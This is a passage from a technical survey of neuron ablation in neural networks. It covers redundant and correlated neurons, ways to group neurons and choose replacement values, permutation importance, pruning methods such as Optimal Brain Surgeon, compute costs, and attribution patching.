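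Testing these neurons one at a time was quite informative. But the selection favoured neurons with large individual effects, and removing a perfectly interchangeable neuron alone has no effect, so the study can't show that interchangeable neurons are rare. A large effect also doesn't guarantee that a group carries information about the question. In Yavuz's other experiment, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, but replacing their values with those from other questions barely changed it.

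*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) also found joint effects below the sum when it removed learned features (patterns across many neurons) from Geneformer, a model of gene activity. The effect of removing two features together was 0.74 times the sum of their individual effects, and for three features it was 0.59 times the sum. The paper attributes this to redundancy and concludes that the model doesn't combine these features in AND-like operations. If the effects measure damage, this interpretation makes the same sign error that Rai and Ganguly made with attention heads. If they measure the size of a change but not its direction, the joint effect can fall below the sum even when the features are purely additive, because changes in opposite directions cancel.

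### Choosing which neurons to remove together

Removing interchangeable neurons together reveals damage that removing them one at a time does not, but these neurons are hard to find. A layer of 8,960 neurons has about 40 million pairs and far more groups of three or more, so researchers need a way to choose which groups to test.

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues made an early proposal to group neurons by correlation. They studied the language models BERT and XLNet, and used "neurons" to mean the 9,984 coordinates of the layers' output vectors, not the hidden units of the MLP blocks. They recorded each coordinate's activation on roughly 44,000 tokens of text and computed the correlation r between each pair. They defined the distance between two coordinates as 1 − |r|, so strongly correlated coordinates were close whether the correlation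 was positive or negative. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the closest clusters, measured by the average distance between their members, until it reached a chosen limit.

Dalvi and colleagues kept one random coordinate from each cluster and trained classifiers on the reduced set for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. With the distance limit set to 0.7, they could discard 85% of BERT's coordinates and 92% of XLNet's without lowering average accuracy.

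About 1,500 of BERT's coordinates still contain enough information for the classifiers, but this doesn't mean the other 85% are copies. A distance of 0.7 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.3, at which one coordinate accounts for 9% of the variance of another. Dalvi and colleagues also trained new classifiers on the surviving coordinates rather than ablating the language model itself. A new classifier can be trained to use whichever coordinates remain, which isn't true of the original model's later layers.

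With a stricter limit of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained coordinates from only one layer or from adjacent layers. This is partly expected in a transformer, because a coordinate of the running vector often has a similar value one layer later.

In cumulative ablation, the researcher ranks the neurons by some score and removes them in that order without restoring any, measuring performance after each removal. This doesn't require defining groups. Amjad and colleagues preferred it to single ablation because their networks had so many redundant neurons that removing one often had a negligible effect. They trained image classifiers on three datasets, with 35 to 50 networks per setting, and ranked neurons by several measures, including mutual information, which is how much a neuron's activation reveals about the correct class.

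In the digit classifiers, removing the neurons with the least information first was worse than removing neurons at random when the ranking covered the whole network. First-layer neurons individually carry little information about the class, but the second layer builds on them. Following a network-wide ranking therefore removes most of the first layer before reaching the second, where many neurons are redundant. When Amjad and colleagues ranked each layer separately, neurons with more information generally mattered more, at least in networks with ReLU activations. Results were less clear for networks with sigmoid activations or batch normalisation (a rescaling of activations during training).

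Cumulative ablation also indicated how much redundancy a layer had. Destroying one network's ability to classify images required removing about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons in its fourth hidden layer, even though 100 of those neurons were enough for full performance.

The drop in performance at each step is weak evidence of how important the neuron removed at that step is. In network B, removing either neuron first has no effect, but then removing the other eliminates all remaining performance. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, performance stayed nearly normal as the researchers masked more neurons, then collapsed at a certain number. The neuron that triggers such a collapse may be no more important than the ones masked before it.

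Ranking neurons by mutual information has a similar problem. Amjad and colleagues point out that two identical informative neurons both rank highly, even though one would be enough if the outgoing weights were adjusted. They also note that neurons that are informative only in combination rank at the bottom.

In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) grouped neurons in image networks by the visual features they respond to. They started with a target neuron and the 50 image patches that activate it most, then looked for the neurons in the preceding layer whose removal would most change that list of patches. There were too many combinations to test, so they scored each neuron with integrated gradients, which average the gradient as activations rise from zero to their actual values, and kept the top 16. They grouped these neurons by similarities between the patches that activate them. A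 neuron that responds to several kinds of feature can belong to several groups.

Masking the selected neurons lowered accuracy much more than masking random ones. At one layer of the image classifier GoogLeNet, masking the selected neurons reduced accuracy almost to zero, while random masking had little effect. Cao and colleagues also tested whether adding up the scores of a set of neurons predicted how much the list of patches would change when they removed the whole set. The correlation was above 0.6 for single neurons but weakened as the sets grew towards 50 neurons. This would be expected if interactions between neurons matter more in larger sets, because a sum of single scores leaves them out.

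### Finding groups from neurons that matter together

Shilov and colleagues found the "an" group without deciding in advance what behaviour to look for. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they used every MLP neuron's activation and gradient to estimate its influence on the model's top prediction, and kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer.

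Shilov and colleagues then built a graph in which each neuron is a node. They linked two neurons if the pair appeared together among the top five of their layers much more often than their individual frequencies would predict. Raw counts would link unrelated neurons that both appear often. For example, two unrelated neurons that each appear on 1% of the ten million prompts will appear together on about 1,000 of them by chance. For each link, they required at least five joint appearances and a z-score of at least 8, meaning a count at least eight standard deviations above expectation.

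The researchers used the Leiden algorithm to divide the graph into communities, groups of neurons with strong links to each other. They pooled the results from six resolution settings, which control how finely the algorithm divides the graph. They removed 17 "always on" neurons and discarded communities of more than 128 neurons.

A link in this graph means only that two neurons tend to matter on the same prompts, so each community still needed a causal test. Shilov and colleagues used new prompts and made three interventions at the last token, in all or some of the layers that the community spans:

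- **Necessity:** setting the community's neurons to zero must change the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** setting all the other MLP neurons in those layers to zero, except the "always on" ones, must change it by no more than 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** setting the community and those other neurons to zero together must change it by at least 0.7.

The third test is needed because any group of neurons would pass the sufficiency test if the prediction hardly depended on the MLP neurons in those layers.

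On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The figure fell to 8.7% when the same community had to pass in at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. These prompts are only partly explained, because the tests cover the chosen layers and leave the rest of the model running.

As a random baseline, the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, which preserved each community's size and the layers it spanned. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones in the same run. That is high for groups with no intended function. Presumably some passed because thousands of groups were tested in many combinations of layers, and a shuffled group may still contain the one neuron that a layer depends on. The real communities clearly do better than chance,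 but not every prompt in the 10.3% is good evidence of a meaningful group.

The same comparison included communities built from activation size, without gradients. They covered between 2.5% and 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups. Grouping neurons that were strongly active on the same prompts therefore did not help find groups that passed the tests. This is a reason not to treat co-activation as evidence of a shared function, although ranking neurons by activation size is not the same as measuring their correlation.

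This method will miss some interchangeable neurons. A neuron that becomes active only after another has failed, as in network E or the backup heads of language models, won't rank among the most important neurons on an ordinary run. The method also ignores neurons that act at earlier token positions, so Shilov and colleagues say that small groups could explain more than 10.3% of the model's behaviour.

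### Boundaries, overlap and credit

Researchers still have to decide which neurons belong to a group. In the "an" experiment, the neurons in layers 5 and 14 alone kept the divergence at 0.07, almost as low as all six did, so the group could consist of just those two if the test is sufficiency. A necessity test requires a larger group, because removing those two gives a divergence of only 0.65, below the threshold of 0.7. Sufficiency tests tend to produce smaller groups than necessity tests, and redundancy increases the difference in size.

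Coverage also depends on the search settings. The best single resolution covered 5.7% of prompts, while all six together covered 10.3%. The best pair of resolutions didn't include the best single one, so there seems to be no natural scale at which to divide the network. Lowering the maximum group size from 128 neurons to 16 reduced coverage to 6.7%. Yavuz's smallest subsets have a similar limitation, since they are the smallest only among subsets of the 12 selected neurons.

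A neuron may also have several functions. At any one resolution, Leiden assigns each neuron to a single community, which can separate neurons that work together or leave a shared neuron out of one of its groups. Pooling six resolutions allows some overlap, and NeurFlow allows it directly. But when groups overlap, their scores can't simply be added, because that would count the damage from removing a shared neuron more than once.

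A group score also doesn't show how much each member contributes. Removing all six "an" neurons raises KL divergence by 4.50. Adding the layer-14 neuron back first reverses 3.88 of that rise, but removing it first, while the other five are still in place, raises KL divergence by about 0.01 at most. Dividing the total equally would give every neuron 0.75, even though their effects differ when the group is reduced to two or three members.

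## What replaces a removed neuron, and whether the others adjust

Ablating a neuron always replaces its activation with another value, and the neuron's importance score depends on that value. The score also depends on whether the remaining weights stay fixed or change to compensate. When neurons are correlated, these two choices can move a neuron from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

### Four replacement values

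Zero ablation sets the neuron's activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to its average over a reference set of inputs. Resampling replaces it with the neuron's activation on another input, chosen at random. Conditional replacement also draws a value at random, but only from those the neuron takes when the other neurons have their current activations.

The table compares the four for a neuron whose activation has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The neuron adds its activation directly to the output, and the other neurons predict 90% of its variance.

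| Replacement | Question it answers | Mean squared change in output |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | How much does the output depend on the neuron's whole activation, including any part that never varies? | 26 |
| Mean | How much does the output depend on the neuron's variation around its average? | 1 |
| Resampled | How much does it matter that the activation comes from this input and not another? | 2 |
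| Conditional | How much does the neuron add to what the other neurons already convey? | 0.2 |

Zero ablation has by far the largest effect because it removes both the constant contribution of 5 and the variation (25 + 1). Resampling has twice the effect of mean ablation because it removes the correct variation and adds an equal amount of unrelated variation. Conditional replacement keeps the part the other neurons predict and resamples only the remaining tenth.

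In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage: deletion, which removes information about the input, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make later layers treat the input as a different one, or give them a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Li and Janson argue that an importance score should measure only deletion. Correlation makes spoofing hard to avoid, because the correlated neuron still carries the true value and the replacement conflicts with it.

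### Pairs of activations that never occur together

If two neurons have normally distributed activations with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.95, the difference between their activations has a standard deviation of only 0.32. Resampling one neuron and leaving the other alone raises this to 1.41. About half of the new pairs of activations then differ by more than 0.95 (three times the original standard deviation of the difference), compared with 0.3% of ordinary pairs. Mean ablation has a smaller effect, but about a third of the pairs still differ by that much.

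Now suppose a ReLU neuron in the next layer computes max(0, a₁ − a₂ − 1) and contributes to the output with weight c. It fires on fewer than one in a thousand ordinary inputs, so training does little to correct c. After we resample the first neuron, the ReLU neuron fires on 24% of inputs. The first neuron's score then depends heavily on c, even though c has almost no effect on the intact network.

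As with networks B and C, the score depends on extrapolation beyond the network's normal operation. In this example, changing the two neurons together avoids the problem. Setting both to their means gives (0, 0), an ordinary combination, and copying both from the same donor input gives a pair that really occurred. The new pair can still conflict with the rest of the layer if other neurons are correlated with these two.

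### Evidence from permuted input features

Statisticians know this problem from the input features of predictive models. The usual importance score measures how much a model's error rises when one feature's values are shuffled across the data set. This shuffling is the same operation as resampling a neuron. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that includes both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2021) published the argument in a statistics journal as *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation*.

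Hooker and Mentch tested the score on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The first two features both had a weight of 1 and a correlation that the researchers could set, and all the other features were independent. They trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), neural networks with 20 hidden units and linear regressions on 2,000 observations, then ranked the features by permutation.

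When all features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly. When the correlation parameter was 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked the two correlated features above the three others of equal weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear regressions still ranked the features correctly. In a variant of the experiment, more data removed the bias when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

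A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on the first of two correlated features, so the second should have had no importance. Shuffling the second feature created points in regions with no training data. A decision tree predicts by averaging nearby training points, and in those regions some trees averaged points selected by their value on the second feature, so the forest's predictions changed with that feature. A hundred neural networks trained on such data agreed closely where there were data but varied widely elsewhere, which made their importance scores unstable. Linear regression avoids both problems here because the true relationship is linear and continues unchanged outside the data.

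Much of this also applies to hidden neurons, because the later layers are a model whose input features are the activations of the layer before. Ranking neurons by resampling could therefore give a different result in a second network trained from a different random seed.

In the simulation, permutation overstated the importance of correlated features, but ablating a single hidden neuron can also understate its importance, as in network B. The simulation also has a true relationship against which to judge the model's predictions outside the data. The later layers of a network have no such standard, because whatever they compute from an unusual combination of activations is what the network really does with it. That result may still tell us little about how the network handles ordinary inputs.

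### Twelve neurons that matter when zeroed but not when swapped

Yavuz's experiment shows how much the effects of two replacement values can differ. He asked Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 600 million parameters, ten questions about capital cities, each with two lettered options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". For each question, he chose 12 neurons from two layers, mainly by how much zeroing them lowered the margin between the right letter and the wrong one. Zeroing the 12 neurons cut this margin by 27%.

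Zeroing the chosen neurons lowered the margin by 27% on the median question (95% interval 26% to 30%), while zeroing 12 random neurons had no measurable effect. The chosen neurons' individual effects added up to almost exactly their combined effect. Zeroing them also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the neurons help the model to answer.

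Yet copying the 12 activations from a different capital question changed the margin by 1% at most, even when the other question had a different correct letter. Replacing them with their average over other capital questions had no effect either. The activations were almost the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from the mean of 0.12, or about 5% of the size. If the neurons' effect on the margin is proportional to the change in their activations, swapping them should have about 5% of the effect of zeroing them, or roughly one percentage point of margin.

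The model relies on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and the experiment gives no evidence that they carry information about Paris or any other answer. The same neuron had the largest effect on all ten questions, which also suggests a general role. Zeroing such a neuron moves its activation away from the mean by about 20 times its typical deviation, so part of the damage could come from pushing the model outside the range of activations it normally handles.

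The replacement values came only from other capital questions in the same format. These neurons may well take different values on other kinds of text, and could for instance respond to multiple-choice questions in general. If so, replacing their values with averages over a broad sample of text would produce a larger effect. Mean ablation and resampling therefore measure a neuron's effect relative to the chosen reference set.

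When pruning a network, an engineer can delete a nearly constant neuron and add its average contribution to the constants in the next layer. The network then behaves almost as before on inputs like these, even though the neuron ranked as important under zero ablation.

### Why zero and mean ablation often agree

In other studies, the choice between zero and the mean makes little difference. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its main experiments with both. It used five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and selected a group of neurons for each of six tasks, including arithmetic, logic and multiple-choice science questions. It then ablated each group and measured the accuracy lost on every task. Across 180 pairings of a task with a group, the losses under zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.80 when one gradient method selected the neurons and 0.86 when another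 did. With stricter selection, the correlation was between 0.91 and 0.98.

Both results can be true because the two studies chose their neurons differently. Yavuz looked for neurons with a large effect when set to zero, which a neuron can have just because its activation is large and constant. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used gradients to estimate the effect of swapping in each neuron's activation from a corrupted prompt. A neuron whose activation hardly changes between prompts scores near zero on this measure, so the selection would have excluded most neurons like those Yavuz found.

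The measure of damage also differs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* counted lost accuracy, but the right answer stays ahead when its margin falls by 27%, so zeroing and swapping would both have appeared harmless if Yavuz had measured only accuracy. In his two-hop experiment, the neurons he selected by zeroing were about as sensitive to values from another question as to zeros, which supports the view that the choice of neurons explains the difference.

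Single neurons may also get different scores under the two ablations even when the accuracy losses for whole groups are highly correlated. The groups typically had hundreds or thousands of neurons, so differences between neurons could average out. Some disagreement remained even for groups. In the two Llama models, the group chosen by one selection method had a clearly smaller effect under mean ablation. Measured as the accuracy loss beyond that from ablating a random group, divided by the model's original accuracy, the effect fell from about 0.49 to between 0.36 and 0.39.

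### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which sets a component to the constant that does the least damage, meaning the one that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, on average over the task. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it draws from, which can't be lower than the damage done by the best constant. If another such replacement does more damage, Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing, since both replacements delete all the information that the component carried about the input.

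They compared the methods on attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, using the same name-completion task as Chen, Yang and colleagues. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 11% as much as zeroing. On their reading, two-thirds of the damage from mean ablation of a typical component did not come from losing its information.

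The choice of replacement also changed the ranking. As a reference, Li and Janson replaced each activation with its value on a matched prompt that had different names, which keeps most of the context the same. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zeroing. The matched prompts aren't a ground truth, so these correlations show how well two reasonable methods agree, not whether either is correct.

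The gain may be smaller for neurons, because the search can adjust only one number for a neuron but many for an attention head, whose activation is a vector. The search also takes time. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in language models, starts from the mean and adjusts each component's constant for up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent.

Optimal ablation doesn't solve the problem of correlated neurons. In network B, zeroing one neuron already does no damage, so the best constant can't do any either. In network C, the output is max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 1), and if the two neurons always fire together, zeroing either one keeps the output at zero. But if we fix the first neuron at 1, the output equals a₂, as it did before. Optimal ablation therefore gives both neurons in C a score of zero, although the later layer reads both of them. It measures how well the network could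 do with one neuron held fixed, and here the other neuron can supply everything that is missing.

### Conditional replacement and its price

Conditional replacement avoids contradictions by drawing only values that fit the other neurons' activations. For the two neurons with a correlation of 0.95, it would replace one neuron's activation with a value close to the other's. The later layers then receive an ordinary pair of values and don't have to extrapolate.

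The drawback of choosing a replacement value that fits the other neurons is that a neuron with a perfect copy always scores zero. The only value that fits the copy is the one the neuron already had, so the replacement changes nothing. Such a neuron also scores zero on Gutknecht and colleagues' measure of the information that only one neuron adds.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, calculate conditional importance for a linear model with weights β₁, β₂ and β₃. The first two inputs have a correlation of ρ, the third is independent of both, and all three have a variance of 1. The conditional importance of the first input is β₁²(1 − ρ²), which shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1 or −1. The third input can then outrank the first two even if its weight is very small and theirs are large.

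A related score has the opposite fault of crediting an input that the model ignores. It fixes one input and averages the output over the others given that input, rather than redrawing one input given the rest. The score is the variance of this average. If β₂ and β₃ are zero, the model ignores the second input, but that input still scores ρ²β₁² because it predicts the first. When ρ is 0.95, this is about 90% of the first input's score. The score is a sensible measure of what an input reveals about the output, but not of what the model uses. Zhu and Apley show that some conditional versions of the Shapley value have the same fault.

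Exact conditional replacement could give almost every neuron in a wide layer a score of zero. Each MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons that all read the same vector of 4,096 numbers. In general, one could work out that vector from 14,335 of the activations and then calculate the remaining one exactly, so its replacement would equal the original. Li and Janson likewise note that internal components are often deterministically related, unlike the features statisticians usually study.

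Practical versions therefore condition on less information. One method, from work on random forests, sorts the data into bins by the values of a few strongly correlated features and shuffles a feature only within each bin. Zhu and Apley point out that with many correlated features, the bins must be wide to contain enough data, and shuffling within them makes the model extrapolate again. Language-model researchers often take the replacement from a matched prompt instead, which keeps the context similar without modelling the other neurons. This requires a task with a fixed template, and Li and Janson warn that the matched prompt can reveal useful information about the original.

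### Fidelity to the model or to the data

Hooker and Mentch consider extrapolation a more serious error than understating the importance of correlated inputs, and they recommend conditional replacement or retraining. Zhu and Apley consider the two errors equally serious. They want a score to describe the function the model computes, so an input the model doesn't use should score zero, and an input with a weight of β should get the same credit whether or not it is correlated with another input.

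Their best argument is that scores that divide up the variation in the output can understate an input's effect if the correlation breaks. Suppose two inputs have equal weights and a strong negative correlation. Their contributions nearly cancel in the training data, so both scores are close to zero. If someone later changes one input independently of the other, the output changes a lot.

Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) argue in their survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, that a model's response to combinations absent from its training data may be an accident of training, and that such combinations will probably not occur in use. However, they don't treat conditional permutation as a simple fix, because it changes what the score means.

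For neurons, the answer to this dispute depends largely on what the researcher plans to do. An engineer who switches off one neuron in a deployed model puts the network into the same unusual state as single ablation, so ablation measures the damage to expect, and fidelity to the model is the right standard. For someone who wants to explain how the network handles ordinary text, that measurement is less useful than a score that stays close to activations that really occur.

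Zhu and Apley propose a way to avoid both errors. They measure how the output responds to many small changes in one input, each starting from a real data point, and add up these effects across the input's range. Suppose the two activations in each of networks B and C rise together from 0 to 1. The output responds to each neuron during the first half of the rise in B and during the second half in C. In both networks, each neuron gets credit for 0.5 of the total increase of 1. This division is fair, but it can't distinguish interchangeable neurons from complementary ones. Zhu and Apley developed and tested the method on input features, not hidden neurons.

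In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) propose two conditional methods and a third that adapts the plots Zhu and Apley's method builds on. They report that these methods reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Statisticians largely agree that shuffling one correlated feature on its own is unreliable, but they have not settled on a replacement.

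### Letting the other weights adjust

All the scores so far keep the network's weights fixed. Another option is to remove the neuron, refit the remaining weights and measure how much performance is still lost. A linear readout makes the difference easy to calculate.

Let the prediction be a constant plus a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ, with weights that minimise the mean squared error. Each activation is centred to have mean 0. The removed neuron has weight w, and its activation has variance σ².

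If the other weights stay frozen, setting the neuron to its mean changes each prediction by −wa. The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every activation, so this change simply adds its own variance to the mean squared error:

rise with frozen weights = w²σ².

Now let the other weights adjust. Split the neuron's activation into the part that a linear combination of the other neurons predicts and a remainder. The predicted part accounts for a share R² of the variance, so the remainder has a variance of σ²(1 − R²). By changing their weights, the other neurons can reproduce the predicted part exactly. They can't reproduce any of the remainder, because it is uncorrelated with all of them. Therefore

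rise after refitting = w²σ²(1 − R²).

If two neurons each have a variance of 1 and a weight of 1, and their correlation is 0.95, then each explains R² = 0.95² = 0.9025 of the other's variance. Removing one raises the error by 1 if the other's weight is frozen, but only by 0.0975 after refitting, which increases the remaining neuron's weight from 1 to 1.95. The table adds a third neuron, independent of the other two, with a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.4.

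| Neurons removed | Rise in error, other weights frozen | Rise in error, other weights refitted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.0975 |
| Second | 1 | 0.0975 |
| Third | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| First and second | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The third neuron ranks last when the remaining weights are frozen and first when they are refitted. Each ranking is correct for its own condition. Neither column of single removals shows that removing the first two neurons together would raise the error by 3.9.

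Removing the neurons one at a time, with a refit after each removal, increases the error by the same total as removing both together. The first removal adds 0.0975. The remaining neuron then has a weight of 1.95 and no correlated neuron to compensate for its loss, so removing it adds 1.95² = 3.8025, for a total of 3.9. A pruning method that recalculates its scores after every removal would give the remaining neuron a high score and keep it, while one that calculates all its scores at the start would delete both.

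Hooker and Mentch prove that refitting and conditional replacement measure essentially the same thing in linear models. Conditional replacement gives 2w²σ²(1 − R²), where the factor of 2 comes from adding unrelated variation, as with ordinary resampling. They repeated their simulation with several conditional and retraining scores, which all put the features in the same order and reduced the importance of the two correlated features. Dividing by 1 − R² would undo this reduction, but Hooker and Mentch note that the correction is exact only for linear models. The most reliable check they know of is to remove pairs of features together and retrain.

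They also compared the two approaches on real data, using random forests that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high under the standard permutation score but low when they shuffled it and trained a new model. Screening by permutation score might have chosen temperature over the year, even though the year mattered more after retraining.

In a transformer, the formulas apply exactly only to the output of the MLP block. They measure how well the remaining neurons could reproduce that output if their output vectors were free to change. The squared length of the removed neuron's output vector replaces w². The formulas don't give the effect on the model's final predictions, because later layers respond more strongly to some directions than to others. Estimating R² for thousands of neurons also requires enough text samples. If there are fewer samples than neurons,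 a linear fit can usually predict every neuron perfectly in the sample, and all the refitted scores fall to zero.

### Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon

Two classic pruning methods correspond to the two formulas. Both approximate the network's loss near the end of training by a quadratic function. If the weights change by a vector δ, the loss rises by about ½δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its diagonal entries give the curvature of the loss along each weight, and the other entries describe how pairs of weights interact.

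Optimal Brain Damage (LeCun, Denker and Solla, 1989) keeps only the diagonal of H and scores each weight w by ½hw², where h is the weight's diagonal entry. In the linear readout, h is 2σ², so the score is w²σ², which equals the rise in error when the other weights are frozen. For a single deletion, the quadratic estimate depends only on the diagonal, but when several weights are deleted at once, the off-diagonal entries also matter. For the two correlated neurons, the diagonal scores sum to 2, while removing both raises the error by 3.9.

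Hassibi and Stork's Optimal Brain Surgeon, from 1992, uses the full matrix. It asks how far the loss would rise if the other weights moved to their best new values after the deletion. The score is

w² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ),

where [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is the deleted weight's diagonal entry in the inverse of H. In the linear readout, this entry is 1/[2σ²(1 − R²)], and the score becomes w²σ²(1 − R²). The method also calculates how to change the remaining weights. In the example, it raises the surviving neuron's weight from 1 to 1.95 without any further training.

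Inverting H is impractical for a whole language model because the matrix has a row and a column for every weight. Newer methods work on one layer at a time and are designed to preserve that layer's output on a sample of text. SparseGPT (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) updates the remaining weights as it deletes others, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does. Wanda (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) leaves the remaining weights unchanged. It scores each weight by its absolute value times the overall size of the activation it multiplies. The square of that score is proportional to the formula for frozen weights, with the mean squared activation in place of the variance.

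Both of these methods delete individual weights, not whole neurons, but they show that the choice between the two formulas should depend on the pruning procedure. If the remaining weights won't change, the frozen score predicts the damage from one deletion, and the high scores of correlated neurons are justified. The refitted score is better when the remaining weights will change, as long as it is recalculated after each deletion.

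## The cost of perturbation and the gradient estimates that reduce it

Every ablation needs its own forward pass, a run of the network from input to output. With N neurons and P prompts, ablating each neuron alone takes N × P forward passes, plus one per prompt for the intact network. Ablating every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 × P passes, or about N²P/2. Ablating every subset takes 2^N × P.

### The count for an 8-billion-parameter model

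Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons, so N is 458,752. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports timings for Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size that also has 14,336 neurons per layer. Patching all the neurons of one layer, one at a time, took 53 to 125 seconds per prompt on a single L40S graphics processor (GPU), or about 115 to 270 patches per second. The table assumes 200 per second for Llama on one GPU.

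| What to ablate | Passes per prompt | Time for 1 prompt | Time for 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron | 458,752 | 38 minutes | 2.7 days |
| Each pair within a layer | 3.3 × 10⁹ | 190 days | 52 years |
| Each pair in the network | 1.05 × 10¹¹ | 17 years | 1,700 years |
| Each group of three | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 million years | 250 million years |
| Each subset | about 10^138,098 | – | – |

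Ablating neurons one at a time is feasible at this size, but ablating every pair would take a thousand GPUs nearly two years for 100 prompts. Testing only pairs within a layer would cut the compute by a factor of 32, but it would miss every pair among the six "an" neurons, which are in six different layers.

Testing every subset is feasible for small groups of neurons. At the same speed, all 4,096 subsets of Yavuz's 12 neurons would take about 20 seconds per question. Each further neuron doubles the time, so 30 neurons would take 62 days.

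In the table, a neuron counts as one unit across all token positions. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each position separately in *AtP*, which gives 2.7 billion neurons to test in the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Counted this way, Llama would have 470 million neurons on a prompt of that length, and ablating them one at a time would take 27 days.

### Batching, caching and shortlists

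A GPU can run many altered copies of a prompt at once. This batching uses the hardware better but does not reduce the total arithmetic. The assumed speed of 200 passes per second already includes the speedup from batching.

Caching reduces the arithmetic. Ablating a neuron in layer 20 leaves layers 1 to 19 unchanged, so the experimenter can store their activations once and restart from layer 20. If the neurons are spread evenly over the layers, this saves about half the work for single ablations, but only about a third for pairs, because the run has to restart from the earlier of the two neurons. When the ablation affects only the last token, the experimenter can also reuse everything at earlier positions, since activations in a model like Llama don't depend on later tokens. This saves a lot of work on long prompts. Caching doesn't reduce the number of pairs, which still grows with the square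 of N.

Of these measures, only a shortlist changes how the amount of computation grows with the number of neurons. Kramár and colleagues propose scoring every neuron with an estimate that takes little compute, then measuring the exact effects in descending order of that estimate, a step they call verification. With a shortlist of 1,000 neurons, measuring all 499,500 pairs takes about 42 minutes per prompt.

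Verification removes overrated neurons from the list but can't recover any that the estimate left out. If the estimate predicts the effect of perturbing each neuron alone, both neurons of network B score zero and are left out, even though they are worth testing as a pair.

Kramár and colleagues also tried patching neurons in groups. One version patches fixed blocks and then tests the neurons inside the blocks with large effects. Patching a block that contains both neurons of B does damage of 1, but testing them separately gives each a score of zero again. Another version patches random subsets that include each neuron with probability p. A neuron's score is the average damage when it is patched minus the average damage when it is not. In B, patching one neuron does damage only if the subset also includes the other, so each neuron scores p. Kramár and colleagues treat this as a bias because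 they want the effect of patching each neuron alone. It is useful for finding interchangeable neurons, but measuring it takes many runs, as Shapley estimates do.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the runs with a straight-line approximation. Write F(a) for the output as a function of one neuron's activation, with the rest of its layer held fixed and the later layers recomputed. Replacing the activation a with a value r changes the output by F(r) − F(a). The first-order Taylor expansion of this change is

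F(r) − F(a) ≈ (r − a) × F′(a),

where F′(a) is the gradient. The estimated damage is the negative of this, so replacement by zero gives activation times gradient.

Gradients reduce the computation because one backward pass yields the derivative of one output number with respect to every activation in the network. The pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule one layer at a time. A forward pass on the original prompt supplies every a, a forward pass on the corrupted prompt supplies every r, and the backward pass supplies every F′(a). Scoring a neuron then takes one subtraction and one multiplication. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes per prompt instead of 458,752. According to Kramár and colleagues, pruning researchers used the same expansion from 2016, and Neel Nanda proposed it for activation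 patching in 2022.

Zhang and colleagues found that attribution patching took about 0.29 seconds per layer on Gemma-2-9B, 190 to 430 times faster than patching every neuron. This speedup is smaller than the ratio of pass counts because exact patching gains more from batching.

Some output measures don't work with this method. KL divergence from the intact model's predictions is zero before any ablation and can't be negative, so the intact model is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero, and every neuron scores zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) points out this problem and instead uses measures such as the difference between two logits.

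### How well the straight line fits

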